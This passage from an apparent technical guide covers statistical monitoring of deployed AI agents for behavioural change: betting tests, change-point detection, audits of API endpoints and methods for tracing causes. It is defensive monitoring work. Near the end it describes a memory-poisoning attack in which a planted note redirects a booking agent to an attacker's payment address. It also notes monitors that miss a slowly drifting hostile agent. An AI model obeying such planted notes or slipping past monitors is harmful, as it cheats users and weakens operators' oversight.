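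Most operators compare each day's runs with the same stored reference sample, so the results are not independent. Medical trials that compare several treatments with one control group have the same problem. The formula in *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* gives a correlation of $n/(n+m)$ between two such comparisons when they share the same $m$ controls and each treatment group has $n$ patients. With 200 reference runs and 200 new runs a day, the correlation between two days' results is 0.5.

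The correlation between daily tests that share a reference sample lowers the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days from 79% to about 51%. The average number of false alarms is still 1.5, so they come in clusters. If the agent's true shell rate is 20%, about one reference sample in fifty will have a rate of 14% or less by chance. With a reference at 14%, about one daily test in five raises a false alarm until the operator replaces the reference. A larger reference sample of 1,000 runs reduces the correlation to 0.17. The Bonferroni correction remains valid for dependent tests.

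Testing a growing or sliding sample after every new observation also produces false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) monitored a language model that scores other models' replies, tracking the gap between its scores and human scores on a fixed set of items. A conventional test on a rolling window, repeated at the 5% level with each new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another. A betting test with a false-alarm limit of 10% raised one in 3%.

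### Testing by betting

A betting test measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that the agent has changed. The gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes part of the current total on each new observation. If the agent hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect a profit, so a large fortune is evidence of change. Statisticians call this running wealth an e-process, and the operator can check it at any time without exceeding the limit on false alarms.

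In the running example, the operator could run the old and new agents side by side on probes and compare one pair of runs at a time. The operator multiplies the wealth by 1.25 if only the new agent starts with the shell, by 0.75 if only the old agent does, and by 1 otherwise. If the agent hasn't changed, the first two outcomes are equally likely, so the multiplier averages exactly 1 whatever the true shell rate.

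The table shows a possible week with 30 pairs of runs a day, in which the shell rate has risen from 20% to 30%.

| Day | Pairs where only the new agent used the shell | Pairs where only the old agent did | Day's multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 1.51 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 9 | 4 | 2.36 | 4.40 |
| 6 | 8 | 3 | 2.51 | 11.06 |
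| 7 | 8 | 4 | 1.89 | 20.86 |

For a 5% limit, the operator raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 1/0.05, or 20, which happens here on the seventh day. The rule comes from Ville's inequality. If $W_t$ is the wealth after $t$ fair bets and $\alpha$ is the limit, then

$$\Pr\left(W_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. No stopping rule can turn fair bets into an expected profit, so the average wealth at the end is at most 1. If more than 5% of gamblers reached 20, their wealth alone would bring the average above 1. The inequality holds however often the operator checks, so the operator can check the result after each pair, stop early, or continue for another week after a disappointing result.

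Being able to stop early means that more runs are needed to reach the same power. For a rise from 20% to 30%, these bets raise the alarm within about 185 pairs half of the time and within about 335 pairs 80% of the time. A one-sided test that looks only once has 80% power with about 230 runs on each side. With multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 1.25 and 0.75, the wealth would hardly grow because the losses would almost cancel the gains.

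The gambler may use everything seen so far to choose each bet, as long as the bet is placed before the next result is seen, so the test can learn what to bet on without setting data aside. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021) built a test of this kind on the MMD in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023) explains that the method estimates the MMD's witness function from earlier data, then bets that the next pair will differ in the same way as the earlier ones.

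Each bet needs a new reference run and a new current run, so if the old agent is no longer available, 200 stored runs allow only 200 bets. The two runs in a pair should come from the same time and the same probe.

### Behavioural shift auditing

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied betting to changes in language models. The auditor sends each prompt to the original model and the current one. A scoring function then rates both replies between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. With $b$ as the original model's score and $b'$ as the current model's, the wealth is multiplied by

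$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Here $\phi$ is a small neural network that assigns each score a number between −1/2 and 1/2. After each batch of prompts, the auditor retrains the network on all the scores so far to make the wealth grow as fast as possible. The auditor uses the new network only for later batches, which keeps the bets fair.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ lets the auditor ignore small changes. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest difference in the average of $\phi$ between their scores, over all permitted networks $\phi$. The null hypothesis is that this distance is at most $\varepsilon$. The test divides the gambler's money by $e^\varepsilon$ after every prompt. With this division, a change within the tolerance can't increase the gambler's money on average, so the limit on false alarms still holds.

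#### Toxicity with no tolerance

The main experiment set $\varepsilon$ to zero and used three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 50,000 unsafe replies to remove its safety training, saving ten checkpoints in the process. The models continued prompts from a public collection designed to elicit toxic text, and Perspective API, an automated classifier, scored the continuations. Each comparison used up to 2,000 prompts in batches of 100, and the researchers repeated it 48 times per checkpoint.

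With the false alarm rate limited to 5%, the test detected almost 80% of cases even for the checkpoints closest to the original model. It needed fewer prompts for checkpoints further away. To measure false alarms, the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds and up to 4,000 prompts. The rate stayed below 5% for all three models, but with only 24 repeats per model, that means at most one false alarm each. The proof is therefore stronger evidence than the experiment that the test keeps to the limit. The researchers also checked the ten altered Llama checkpoints. Nine produced no false alarms, and one produced two in 24 repeats (8%), which could easily be due to chance.

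Richter and colleagues also repeated a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch of 25 prompts. It raised false alarms in 8.3% of repeats for two models and none for the third, or 4 in 72 overall, compared with 1 in 72 for the betting test. This is weak evidence that repeated testing inflates the false-alarm rate. The increase is also smaller than expected in theory, where testing a growing sample 160 times would raise the false-alarm rate of a simple test on averages to about 40%. This is probably because both sets of replies answered the same prompts, so their scores rose and fell together, which makes an ordinary two-sample test too cautious.

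#### Choosing the tolerance

Richter and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ by measuring a difference that an auditor might consider acceptable, then testing whether another change exceeded it.

| Difference used to set the tolerance | $\varepsilon$ | Models compared with the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with other sampling settings | 0.0038 | Five versions tuned on unrelated tasks (toxicity) | All five detected in every repeat |
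| Llama 3 8B and a version trained to refuse less | 0.076 | The same five versions | Detection fell away as the tolerance approached this value |
| Llama 3 8B with and without worked examples in the prompt | 0.0072 | Aya-23-8B (translation) | Detected in nearly all of 32 repeats after about 100 prompts |
| Llama 3 70B with and without worked examples | 0.0604 | Aya-23-35B (translation) | No detection in 10 repeats of up to 600 prompts |

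The toxicity comparisons used 24 repeats of 4,000 prompts. In two settings where the tolerance exceeded the estimated distance, one tuned model still caused three alarms in 24 repeats. A correct test would produce three or more alarms about 12% of the time in any one setting.

The translation tests covered French and Spanish and scored replies with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. For the smaller models, worked examples raised the average score only from 0.168 to 0.177, whereas Aya-23-8B scored 0.297. For the larger models, worked examples raised it from 0.079 to 0.121, almost as high as Aya-23-35B's 0.123, so the tolerance was about as large as the change under test. An operator who sets the tolerance this way could miss a 55% improvement, or a loss of similar size, because adding worked examples to the prompt changes the score by about as much.

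For a yes-or-no score, such as whether a run starts with the shell, the distance is just under the change in the rate, so a rise from 20% to 30% gives a distance of almost 0.10. For other scores, a distance of 0.076 means that at least 7.6% of replies would need a different score for the two distributions to match. The share may be higher because the network detects only the differences it can learn. The estimated distances kept growing as the researchers added training data, so the operator should estimate $\varepsilon$ with about as many runs as the test will use.

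With a tolerance of 0.05, the test would almost never catch a rise of 5 percentage points, or even one of 10. If the runs in each pair are independent, the best possible bets on a rise from 20% to 30% increase the wealth by about 1.3% per pair, but the fee is about 5%, so the wealth shrinks however many runs the operator collects.

Richter and colleagues claim in their appendix that bets can outgrow the fee whenever the distance exceeds $\varepsilon$. This example contradicts the claim, which is true in general only when $\varepsilon$ is zero. The limit on false alarms still holds, but the operator needs simulations to find out which changes the test can detect at a given tolerance. In this example, the test can detect the change only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.013.

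The method can test agents if each run gets a score, such as the share of its steps that call the shell. But thousands of paired runs cost far more than thousands of short replies. Richter and colleagues also note that the test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only on rare inputs. Random noise in the scores slowed detection in their experiments but didn't change the final detection rates.

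### Detecting a change that comes late

A betting test works best if the change has already happened when monitoring begins. While the agent is stable, the gambler loses money. With the bets in the running example, 30 stable days would typically reduce the wealth to about 0.0001. If the shell rate then rose to 30%, the gambler would need about a month to reach 20, compared with about eight days if the rate had risen at the start.

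Change-point methods avoid this by restarting. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, lets the gambler start again with 1 unit whenever the wealth falls below 1. If $m_t$ is the multiplier from the latest pair, the statistic is

$$C_t = \max(C_{t-1},\,1)\times m_t$$

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure instead gives the gambler one extra unit before every bet, so $R_t = (R_{t-1}+1)\times m_t$. Both procedures accumulate evidence from recent runs without carrying forward old losses.

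Because the gambler can restart forever, a false alarm is certain eventually. The operator therefore controls the average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a general way to guarantee a minimum average run length without assuming that the data come from a particular family of distributions. With fair bets, an alarm threshold of $A$ gives an average of at least $A$ observations before a false alarm.

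At 30 pairs a day, one false alarm a year on average means one every 10,950 pairs. With that number as the CUSUM threshold, detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take about three weeks on average. But the guarantee is very conservative. For an agent with a 20% shell rate, a threshold of around 100 would still give roughly one false alarm a year, and it would detect the rise in about ten days or less, even after months of stability. The operator can find such a threshold by simulating the procedure on reference runs.

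A detector that averages one false alarm a year can raise one much sooner. If the risk is the same every day, the probability of a false alarm in the first month is about 8%. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, found that thresholds based on large-sample approximations can miss the intended average by a wide margin. They use simulation to set a threshold that varies over time to keep the false-alarm risk the same at every step.

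#### Kernel versions

*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) applies the same idea with kernels, comparing incoming observations with stored reference data. Its method subtracts a fixed allowance from each estimated difference, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero when it becomes negative. The allowance determines the smallest change, measured by the MMD, that the method can detect.

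The scan statistic in *Scan $B$-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection* (2015) compares the latest block of data with many blocks from the reference and averages the squared MMDs. It needs a large reference sample and a change that lasts. Short blocks reveal a large change quickly, but a small change may never stand out within a single block. A cumulative sum can detect such a change by adding up weak evidence over many days.

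*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) combines restarting with learned bets. At each step, the method picks a time when a change might have occurred and trains a classifier to separate the data before and after that point. It then bets on how the classifier's score for the next observation will compare with its average score on a reference set. Every bet uses the same reference set, so the operator doesn't need to keep running the old system.

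The tests used restaurant reviews, bird photographs and drafts of clinical notes written by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco. The clinical data came from the 60 days before and the 60 days after a known model update. Methods that learned what to measure detected this update faster than methods that measured a fixed feature. One version, which used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about each text, was the fastest on the reviews, where mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. Embeddings worked better on the clinical notes, where the update had changed the whole structure.

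Reusing the reference set weakens the guarantee, which then holds only in the limit as the set grows. Zhou and colleagues found that 30 observations were enough to keep the average run length at or above its target in their experiments. But that average is taken over many possible reference sets, and an operator has only one. If an agent's shell rate is 20%, about 12% of reference sets of 30 runs contain three shell runs or fewer. With such a set and bets like those in the running example, the gambler's wealth would grow by about 2% per run even though the agent had not changed. Several hundred reference runs would make this much less likely.

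#### Which error to limit

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) contrasts a limit on the average run length with a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is stricter and often delays detection. The stricter limit suits an auditor who checks whether a provider still serves a certified model, because one false accusation could be harmful. It also suits a check that starts right after an update and ends within a few weeks. An operator who monitors an agent indefinitely should usually control the average run length, because changes can come at any time and a false alarm requires only a follow-up check.

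Li's experiments show that restarting isn't always better. They included the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, with a threshold tuned on 60 unchanged streams. After an update made the scoring model slightly more lenient, the Page–Hinkley test detected the change in 8% of streams on one dataset, whereas the betting test detected it in 97%. The streams were short and the change came a quarter of the way through, so the betting test had little time to lose wealth beforehand. It also learned from earlier data how much to stake.

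### Keeping the reference up to date

All these methods depend on what the reference sample represents. A fixed reference eventually goes out of date. After the operator adds a tool or rewrites the system prompt, comparisons with the old agent will keep raising alarms about that known change.

A rolling reference, such as the previous week's runs, updates automatically but can miss a slow change because the reference shifts too. Suppose the shell rate starts at 20% and rises by one percentage point a week. With 200 runs on each side, a comparison with the previous week detects the change less than 6% of the time, barely more often than it raises a false alarm. After 20 weeks the rate is 40%, and a comparison with the original runs would almost certainly detect the difference.

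*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) examines this trade-off in simulated groups of agents. Monitors with fixed baselines flagged legitimate learning, while those with adaptive baselines missed a hostile agent that changed slowly enough. The researchers conjecture that this trade-off applies to every monitor.

An operator can reduce the problem by keeping two references, a fixed one from the last approved version of the agent and one from recent runs to detect sudden changes. The two tests should share one limit on false alarms. The operator replaces the fixed reference only after reviewing and approving an update, and then restarts the cumulative statistic. The operator should also archive older references and occasionally compare today's agent with the version from a year ago, because a series of small approved changes could add up to a large one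 that nobody approved.

The scoring method also needs checking over time, because if a language model judges the runs, its provider may update it without notice. Li's solution is to keep a set of items with human scores and have the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. A change in the agent can't affect these items, so a shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. With 200 items and one rescored after every five new replies, the betting test detected a real change of judge model in all 60 streams on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 items and one rescored after every twenty replies, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 on each. The items need new human scores if the operator's standards change.

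### Responding to an alarm

When an alarm occurs, the operator should save the runs that caused it, then repeat the comparison with fresh reference and current runs. If the original alarm was a chance result at the 5% threshold, an independent comparison will repeat it 5% of the time. If the operator collects new current runs but reuses the original reference sample, and the two samples are the same size, the repeat rate is about 18%, because an unusual reference sample affects both comparisons.

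The confirmation sample should be larger than the original. Detecting a rise in the shell rate from 20% to 30% with 95% power takes about 480 runs in each sample. The true change is also likely to be smaller than it appeared at the alarm, because chance variation in the same direction helps a statistic cross its threshold. In a betting test without restarts, the operator can continue the same test. Requiring a wealth of 400 limits the probability of a false alarm to 0.25%.

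An alarm may be correct even if a later test doesn't confirm it. The routing fault in Claude Sonnet 4 was far worse at some hours than at others, so runs collected a day later could have looked almost normal. If the saved runs contain something harmful, the operator should investigate even without confirmation.

After confirming a change, the operator needs to know whether it matters. For medical prediction models, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing for a change in the data, then testing for worse performance, and then searching for the patients affected. For an agent, the operator could have people grade a random sample of recent runs, then compare the failure rate for each type of task with the rate in the reference runs.

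*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates part of this response. The system requests correct labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. While the bound stays below a set limit, the system keeps running and makes only corrections that take few resources. Above the limit, it stops making unchecked predictions, passes cases to a person, and may return to an earlier model or retrain. Minimum waiting times prevent it from switching models or retraining too often. In the paper's tests on image benchmarks and a synthetic stream, the system almost never exceeded the error limit without switching to a safe mode.

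An agent can do damage while the operator is still collecting evidence. If the alarm concerns shell commands or payments, the operator can require human approval for those actions until the confirmation is complete. The operator can then look for a cause, starting with the logs of recent changes to the model, prompt, tools and task mix.

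## What a significant shift does not identify

A rejection is evidence that two samples come from different distributions. The operator usually also wants to know what caused the difference, how large it is and whether it does any harm. The operator may not be able to answer these questions from the runs that led to the rejection, even by collecting more of the same kind.

### Two explanations for the same shell rate

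Suppose the agent in the running example starts with the shell in 10% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If 75% of its tasks are easy, its overall shell rate is $0.75 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.50 = 0.20$, as in the earlier runs. The later rate of 30% has at least two possible explanations.

| | Share of hard tasks | Shell rate, easy tasks | Shell rate, hard tasks | Overall shell rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
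| Earlier runs | 25% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Later runs, if only the task mix changed | 50% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Later runs, if only the agent changed | 25% | 20% | 60% | 30% |

An operator who records only whether each run starts with the shell cannot tell whether the task mix or the agent changed. Each later run starts with the shell with probability 0.30 under either explanation. If the runs are independent, any sequence of 200 results is therefore equally likely in both cases. A statistical method that attributes the shift to the task mix in 70% of samples when the mix has changed will also do so in 70% of samples when the agent has changed. With a million runs, the operator could estimate the overall rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, but the cause would be just as uncertain.

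Statisticians call a quantity unidentified if even unlimited data of a given kind could not determine it. Let $h$ be the share of hard tasks, and let $a$ and $b$ be the shell rates on easy and hard tasks. The recorded data determine only that

$$(1-h)\,a + h\,b = 0.30$$

Infinitely many combinations satisfy this equation, including many in which both the mix and the agent changed.

Recording each task's difficulty separates the two explanations. The next table shows how many runs would start with the shell if the counts matched the probabilities exactly.

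| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier runs | 15 of 150 | 25 of 50 |
| Later runs, if only the task mix changed | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Later runs, if only the agent changed | 30 of 150 | 30 of 50 |

If only the mix of difficulties changed, the shell rate within each difficulty stays the same. If only the agent changed, both rates rise by 10 points, and a test that combines the comparisons at the two difficulties gives a p-value of about 1.2%.

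Even among tasks labelled "hard", the shell rate can rise without any change in the agent, because users may bring harder tasks than before. If the agent's behaviour on a given task did change, the cause could be the model's weights, the system prompt, the list of tools or the files present at the start. Unless the agent remembers responses from previous runs, the operator can rule out the environment's later responses (the factor $E$ in the formula for a run), because the agent makes its first tool call before it receives any.

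### What a small p-value leaves open

A p-value doesn't compare one explanation for a change with another, and it depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the change. The rise from 20% to 30% gives a p-value of about 2% with 200 runs in each sample. A rise from 20% to 22% gives the same p-value with about 4,400 runs in each sample, and a p-value below one in a million with 20,000. The operator should report the size of a change as a difference with a confidence interval. For the rise from 20% to 30%, the difference is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 18.

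The p-value also does not depend on the order of runs within a sample. The 60 shell runs in the later sample could reflect a steady rate of 30%, or a rate of 20% in the first 100 runs and 40% in the last 100. The operator can test for a difference between the two halves, and counts of 20 and 40 shell runs would give a p-value of about 0.2%. If the operator monitors with a CUSUM, the last time the statistic fell to 1 or below is a rough estimate of when the change began.

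A rejection doesn't show which runs the change affected either. At the old rate, about 40 of the 200 later runs would have started with the shell, so about 20 are extra. All 20 may come from one customer if that customer's new workflow caused the rise. But if an update made the shell slightly more likely on every task, no particular 20 runs are the extra ones.

The p-value also does not measure harm. The agent may be using the shell to run tests before it edits a file, which could be an improvement, or to delete files that it should leave alone.

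Finally, the test compares actions, and different aims can lead to the same actions. A model that turns to the shell because the search tool has become unreliable may behave just like one that has learned to seek wider access to the machine. The operator can check the simpler explanation by repairing the search tool and rerunning the same tasks. If the shell rate returns to 20%, the faulty tool probably caused the rise. If it doesn't, a change of aims is only one of many remaining explanations.

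### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

A clear statistical result can still leave much unknown, as audits of commercial APIs show. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied Model Equality Testing to 31 endpoints at nine companies, with each endpoint offering one of four Llama models from Meta. They flagged 11 endpoints: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate.

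The auditors regarded both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as acceptable, so they compared each endpoint with both versions and flagged it only if it differed from both. If an endpoint matches one version, this rule raises a false alarm no more often than the comparison with that version alone would. However, the rule has less power to detect real changes. An operator with several approved versions of an agent can use the same rule to limit false alarms about any of them.

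Chance is unlikely to explain the result. The auditors used a 1% threshold, repeated each test on ten samples, and failed an endpoint if at least half of the tests found a significant difference. A faithful endpoint would fail at most 2% of the time under this rule, so the expected number of false failures among 31 endpoints is below one.

The audit could not establish what the providers had done. Quantization, a watermark, fine-tuning or wrongly implemented sampling settings could all produce a rejection. In one printed example, Perplexity's three continuations of a passage about a book all named the same publisher and year, whereas the reference model's varied. Gao and colleagues infer that Perplexity's output was less varied than it should have been. A lower temperature than the auditors requested would have that effect, but so could fine-tuning.

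The size of the difference doesn't identify the cause either. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference (an MMD of 0.03) as GPT-3.5-Turbo was, but a provider can cause a difference that large without replacing the model.

A pass is also hard to interpret. At the time, only Fireworks and Together AI had disclosed optimisations that could alter a model's output. Together AI had mentioned quantization, yet it passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper declares this and says that the company did not see the results before publication.

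Gao and colleagues checked whether a larger MMD meant worse performance, using automatically graded programming tasks. The MMD between two versions accounted for about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. In one pair with a large MMD, both versions solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, but Perplexity's version wrote incorrect code and a 4-bit version wrote nonsense.

### Nine endpoints and three tests

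In 2026, Wang and colleagues compared nine endpoints on OpenRouter with copies of the same models on their own machines. AgentProv accepted seven endpoints, Model Equality Testing accepted one, and the rank-based uniformity test accepted two.

To help interpret the disagreement, the researchers looked for hidden system prompts. An API reports how many tokens it received, and the auditor can calculate how many the request should contain under the model's official format. If the reported number is consistently higher, the provider has added something.

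| Model | Extra tokens | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 7 | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | accepted | rejected | accepted |
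| Qwen3-8B | none | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| Gemma-3-4B | none | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| Mistral-Nemo | none | rejected | rejected | rejected |

Wang and colleagues suggest that hidden prompts changed the text of the replies without changing tool choices. This is plausible, since an added system prompt had that effect in their controlled experiment, but the nine endpoints provide little support for it. Model Equality Testing rejected all five endpoints with extra tokens and three of the four without. The rank-based test rejected four of the five with extra tokens and three of the four without. AgentProv and Model Equality Testing disagreed on four of the five with extra tokens and two of the four without. If extra tokens were unrelated to disagreement, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 40% of the time. Three of the five endpoints had only one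 extra token, which could be a formatting marker instead of an instruction.

Nobody can count the tests' correct decisions without knowing what the providers served. If all nine endpoints used the advertised weights, AgentProv made two mistakes about the model's identity and Model Equality Testing made eight. If several used compressed weights, AgentProv missed some of them. All three tests rejected Mistral-Nemo, which had no extra tokens, but a different model, altered weights or different software could explain that result. For Llama-3.2-3B, the 25 extra tokens could also explain the rejection, but they don't rule out a substitution.

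Wang and colleagues call their interpretations correlational and warn that a rejection does not prove misconduct. They compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the official API, and AgentProv accepted all nine. They treat this only as supporting evidence of honest resale, because OpenRouter's internal configuration remains hidden. An auditor who needs a firmer conclusion has to get the configuration from the provider or access to the system that runs the model.

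### Finding the tasks and runs that differ

An operator has more options than an outside auditor because it has access to the logs and most of the components. A sensible start is to find where the samples differ. With AgentProv, the operator can rank the templates by their terms in the statistic and read the runs behind the largest terms. Wang and colleagues describe this breakdown as a diagnostic because the limit on false alarms applies only to the total statistic. Some template must have the largest term even if nothing has changed. The operator therefore needs a threshold corrected for multiple tests or, better, new runs on a particular template to claim that it changed.

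The breakdown assumes that both samples contain the same tasks in the same proportions. Suppose the operator applies it to live runs and treats easy and hard tasks as two templates. If only the mix of tasks changed, both terms will still be large, because the tool frequencies used to calculate them depend on how often each kind of task occurs.

For kernel tests on text or whole runs, the operator can rank individual runs by the witness function, which is a run's average similarity to the reference sample minus its average similarity to the current one. The operator can then read the 20 current runs with the lowest values and look for something they share.

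Each run's average should exclude the run itself. With 200 runs per sample and a kernel that scores typical pairs at 0.61, including the run shifts its value by about 0.002 towards its own period. The true squared MMD in the earlier example with 768 coordinates was only 0.0004, so these self-comparisons would make the two periods look far more different than they are.

The ranking is useful only if the kernel measures similarity in the behaviour that concerns the operator. If the embeddings mostly reflect the subject of a task, the lowest values will belong to runs on new subjects. A pattern the operator finds by reading runs may also be a coincidence. To check, the operator can turn it into a rule, such as "runs a shell command before opening any file", and count how often it holds in fresh runs from both versions.

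### Comparing runs in the same context

*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) tests for changes that a permitted change of context cannot explain. The context can be anything the operator allows to vary, such as task difficulty, the time of day or an embedding of the user's request. The paper's example is a system that receives animal photographs. A night batch containing only wolves and owls should not cause an alarm, but owls in a daytime batch should.

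The null hypothesis is that behaviour has the same distribution in both periods within every context that occurs in the current sample. For a context $c$, the method estimates the squared MMD between the two periods,

$$U(c) = \lVert \mu_{\text{ref}\mid c} - \mu_{\text{cur}\mid c} \rVert^2$$

and averages it over the contexts of the current runs. Here $\mu_{\text{ref}\mid c}$ and $\mu_{\text{cur}\mid c}$ are the average vectors of reference and current runs in that context. Suppose the operator applies this to the running example, with difficulty as the context and a kernel that scores whether two runs agree on using the shell first. If only the mix changed, the true value of $U$ is zero for both difficulties. If only the agent changed, it is 0.02 for both. When the context is continuous, as with an embedding, few runs share exactly the same value, so the method uses kernel regression to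 learn from runs in similar contexts.

The method sets the threshold by extending shuffling within tasks to contexts that don't form neat groups. It estimates $e(c)$, the probability that a run with context $c$ belongs to the current sample, and randomly relabels each run as "current" with that probability. If only the mix changed, 100 of the 250 easy runs and 100 of the 150 hard runs are current. Each easy run is therefore labelled "current" with probability 40% and each hard run with probability 67%, which preserves the difference in mix.

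The method has two main assumptions, both from research on the effects of medical and social treatments. The first, unconfoundedness, means here that the recorded context accounts for every permitted difference between the periods that could affect behaviour. If difficulty is recorded but users have also switched to larger projects, the test may attribute the effect of project size to the agent. The second, overlap, requires $0 < e(c) < 1$. If this month's users bring tasks in a programming language that never appeared before, the reference contains no comparable tasks.

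The operator must also estimate $e(c)$ with a classifier, so the p-value is only as reliable as that estimate. The context should be something the agent cannot influence. For example, if the operator uses run length as context and an update makes runs longer, the test will treat part of the change as permitted.

### Dividing a shift among several causes

The task mix and the agent's behaviour may both have changed. Suppose hard tasks rose from 25% to 40% of the total, and the agent's shell rate rose from 50% to 60% on hard tasks but stayed at 10% on easy ones. The overall rate would rise from 20% to 30%. The share of that rise attributed to each change depends on whether the operator first substitutes the new task mix or the new shell rate on hard tasks.

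| Order | Contribution of the task mix | Contribution of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first, then agent | 6.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Agent first, then mix | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Average | 6.75 points | 3.25 points |

*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for attributing a change in a quantity of interest to causal mechanisms. The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The graph divides the joint distribution into mechanisms, one for each variable given its direct causes. The method replaces old mechanisms with new ones in every possible order and averages the effect of each replacement on the quantity of interest. Economists call this average the Shapley value. The contributions add up to the whole change, and one of them can be negative if that mechanism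 partly offset the others.

If the question concerns the entire distribution instead of one summary, no averaging is necessary. Budhathoki and colleagues measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which splits into one term per mechanism:

$$D(\tilde P \,\Vert\, P) = \sum_j D\big(\tilde P_{X_j \mid PA_j} \,\Vert\, P_{X_j \mid PA_j}\big)$$

Here $P$ and $\tilde P$ are the old and new distributions, and $PA_j$ is the set of direct causes of variable $X_j$. Under the two original explanations for the 30% rate, the divergence is 0.144 if only the mix changed and 0.038 if only the agent changed. In each case, the component that changed accounts for all of the divergence. The same shift in the shell rate can therefore accompany changes of quite different sizes in the joint distribution of difficulty and tool choice.

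These calculations require the correct causal graph, as *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) also states when describing the method. The graph must stay the same after the change, and each variable must depend only on its direct causes once these are known. Budhathoki and colleagues also assume that one mechanism can change without altering the others, and they exclude adversarial changes.

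These conditions can easily fail. If an update introduces memory, earlier runs begin to affect later ones, which adds an arrow to the graph. If the operator leaves out a variable such as project size, the method will assign its effect to something else. Estimates for rare combinations will also be poor. Only 50 of the earlier runs (25%) were on hard tasks, so the old shell rate on those tasks has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is large relative to the 10-point increase in the example.

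### Swapping one component at a time

An operator who still has the old components can run an experiment instead of relying on a causal graph. They keep the tasks and environment fixed, replace one component (such as the system prompt), and compare the results. Wang and colleagues did this in their hidden-prompt experiment.

Replacing one component at a time can miss causes that act together, as might happen when the same update introduces a new model and a new system prompt.

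| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 20% |
| New model | 20% | 30% |

The increase occurs only when both new components are present. Replacing either component alone in the old agent therefore produces no change, while restoring either old component in the new agent removes the whole increase. Testing all four combinations reveals this. It takes 1,160 runs, at 290 per combination, the number needed for 80% power in a single comparison. A separate tool update would raise the number of combinations to eight.

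The experiment assumes that a swap changes only the intended component. Restoring an old system prompt may violate this assumption if the prompt refers to tools that no longer exist. The operator should mix runs of the different versions in random order so that server load affects all versions equally. The result applies to the tasks in the experiment and may not hold for others.

Often the old model is no longer available. *Recursive Governance* points out that a provider can update a model without any change event inside the company that uses it. The paper proposes regularly checking the provider's API for a new model version. This would catch a version change, but probably not a fault like the misrouting of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. In such a case, the operator can swap every component they control. If none of the swaps explains the shift, and the tasks and environment are fixed, the most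 likely cause is on the provider's side.

### Replacing one memory in a single run

Swaps can also test whether one item in an agent's memory caused a particular action. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that retrieve stored notes before each action. An attacker can plant a note that looks routine but redirects the agent. In one example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five notes. The most suspicious-looking one is harmless, while an ordinary-looking one supplies the attacker's payment address.

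To measure a note's effect, the researchers restore the agent to its state just before an action and continue the run twice. One continuation keeps the original note. In the other, a language model has rewritten the note to remove suspected harmful instructions and keep the useful facts. Both start from the same files and tool states and use the same random seed. The researchers then record four possible effects of the rewriting:

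- The agent's next action changes in its tool, its arguments or the order of its calls.
- A successful attack no longer succeeds.
- A policy violation no longer occurs.
- A task that failed now succeeds.

They repeat each pair three times and take a majority vote on each effect. Replaying every note would be far too slow during live use, so they train a smaller language model to predict the four effects from information available before the action.

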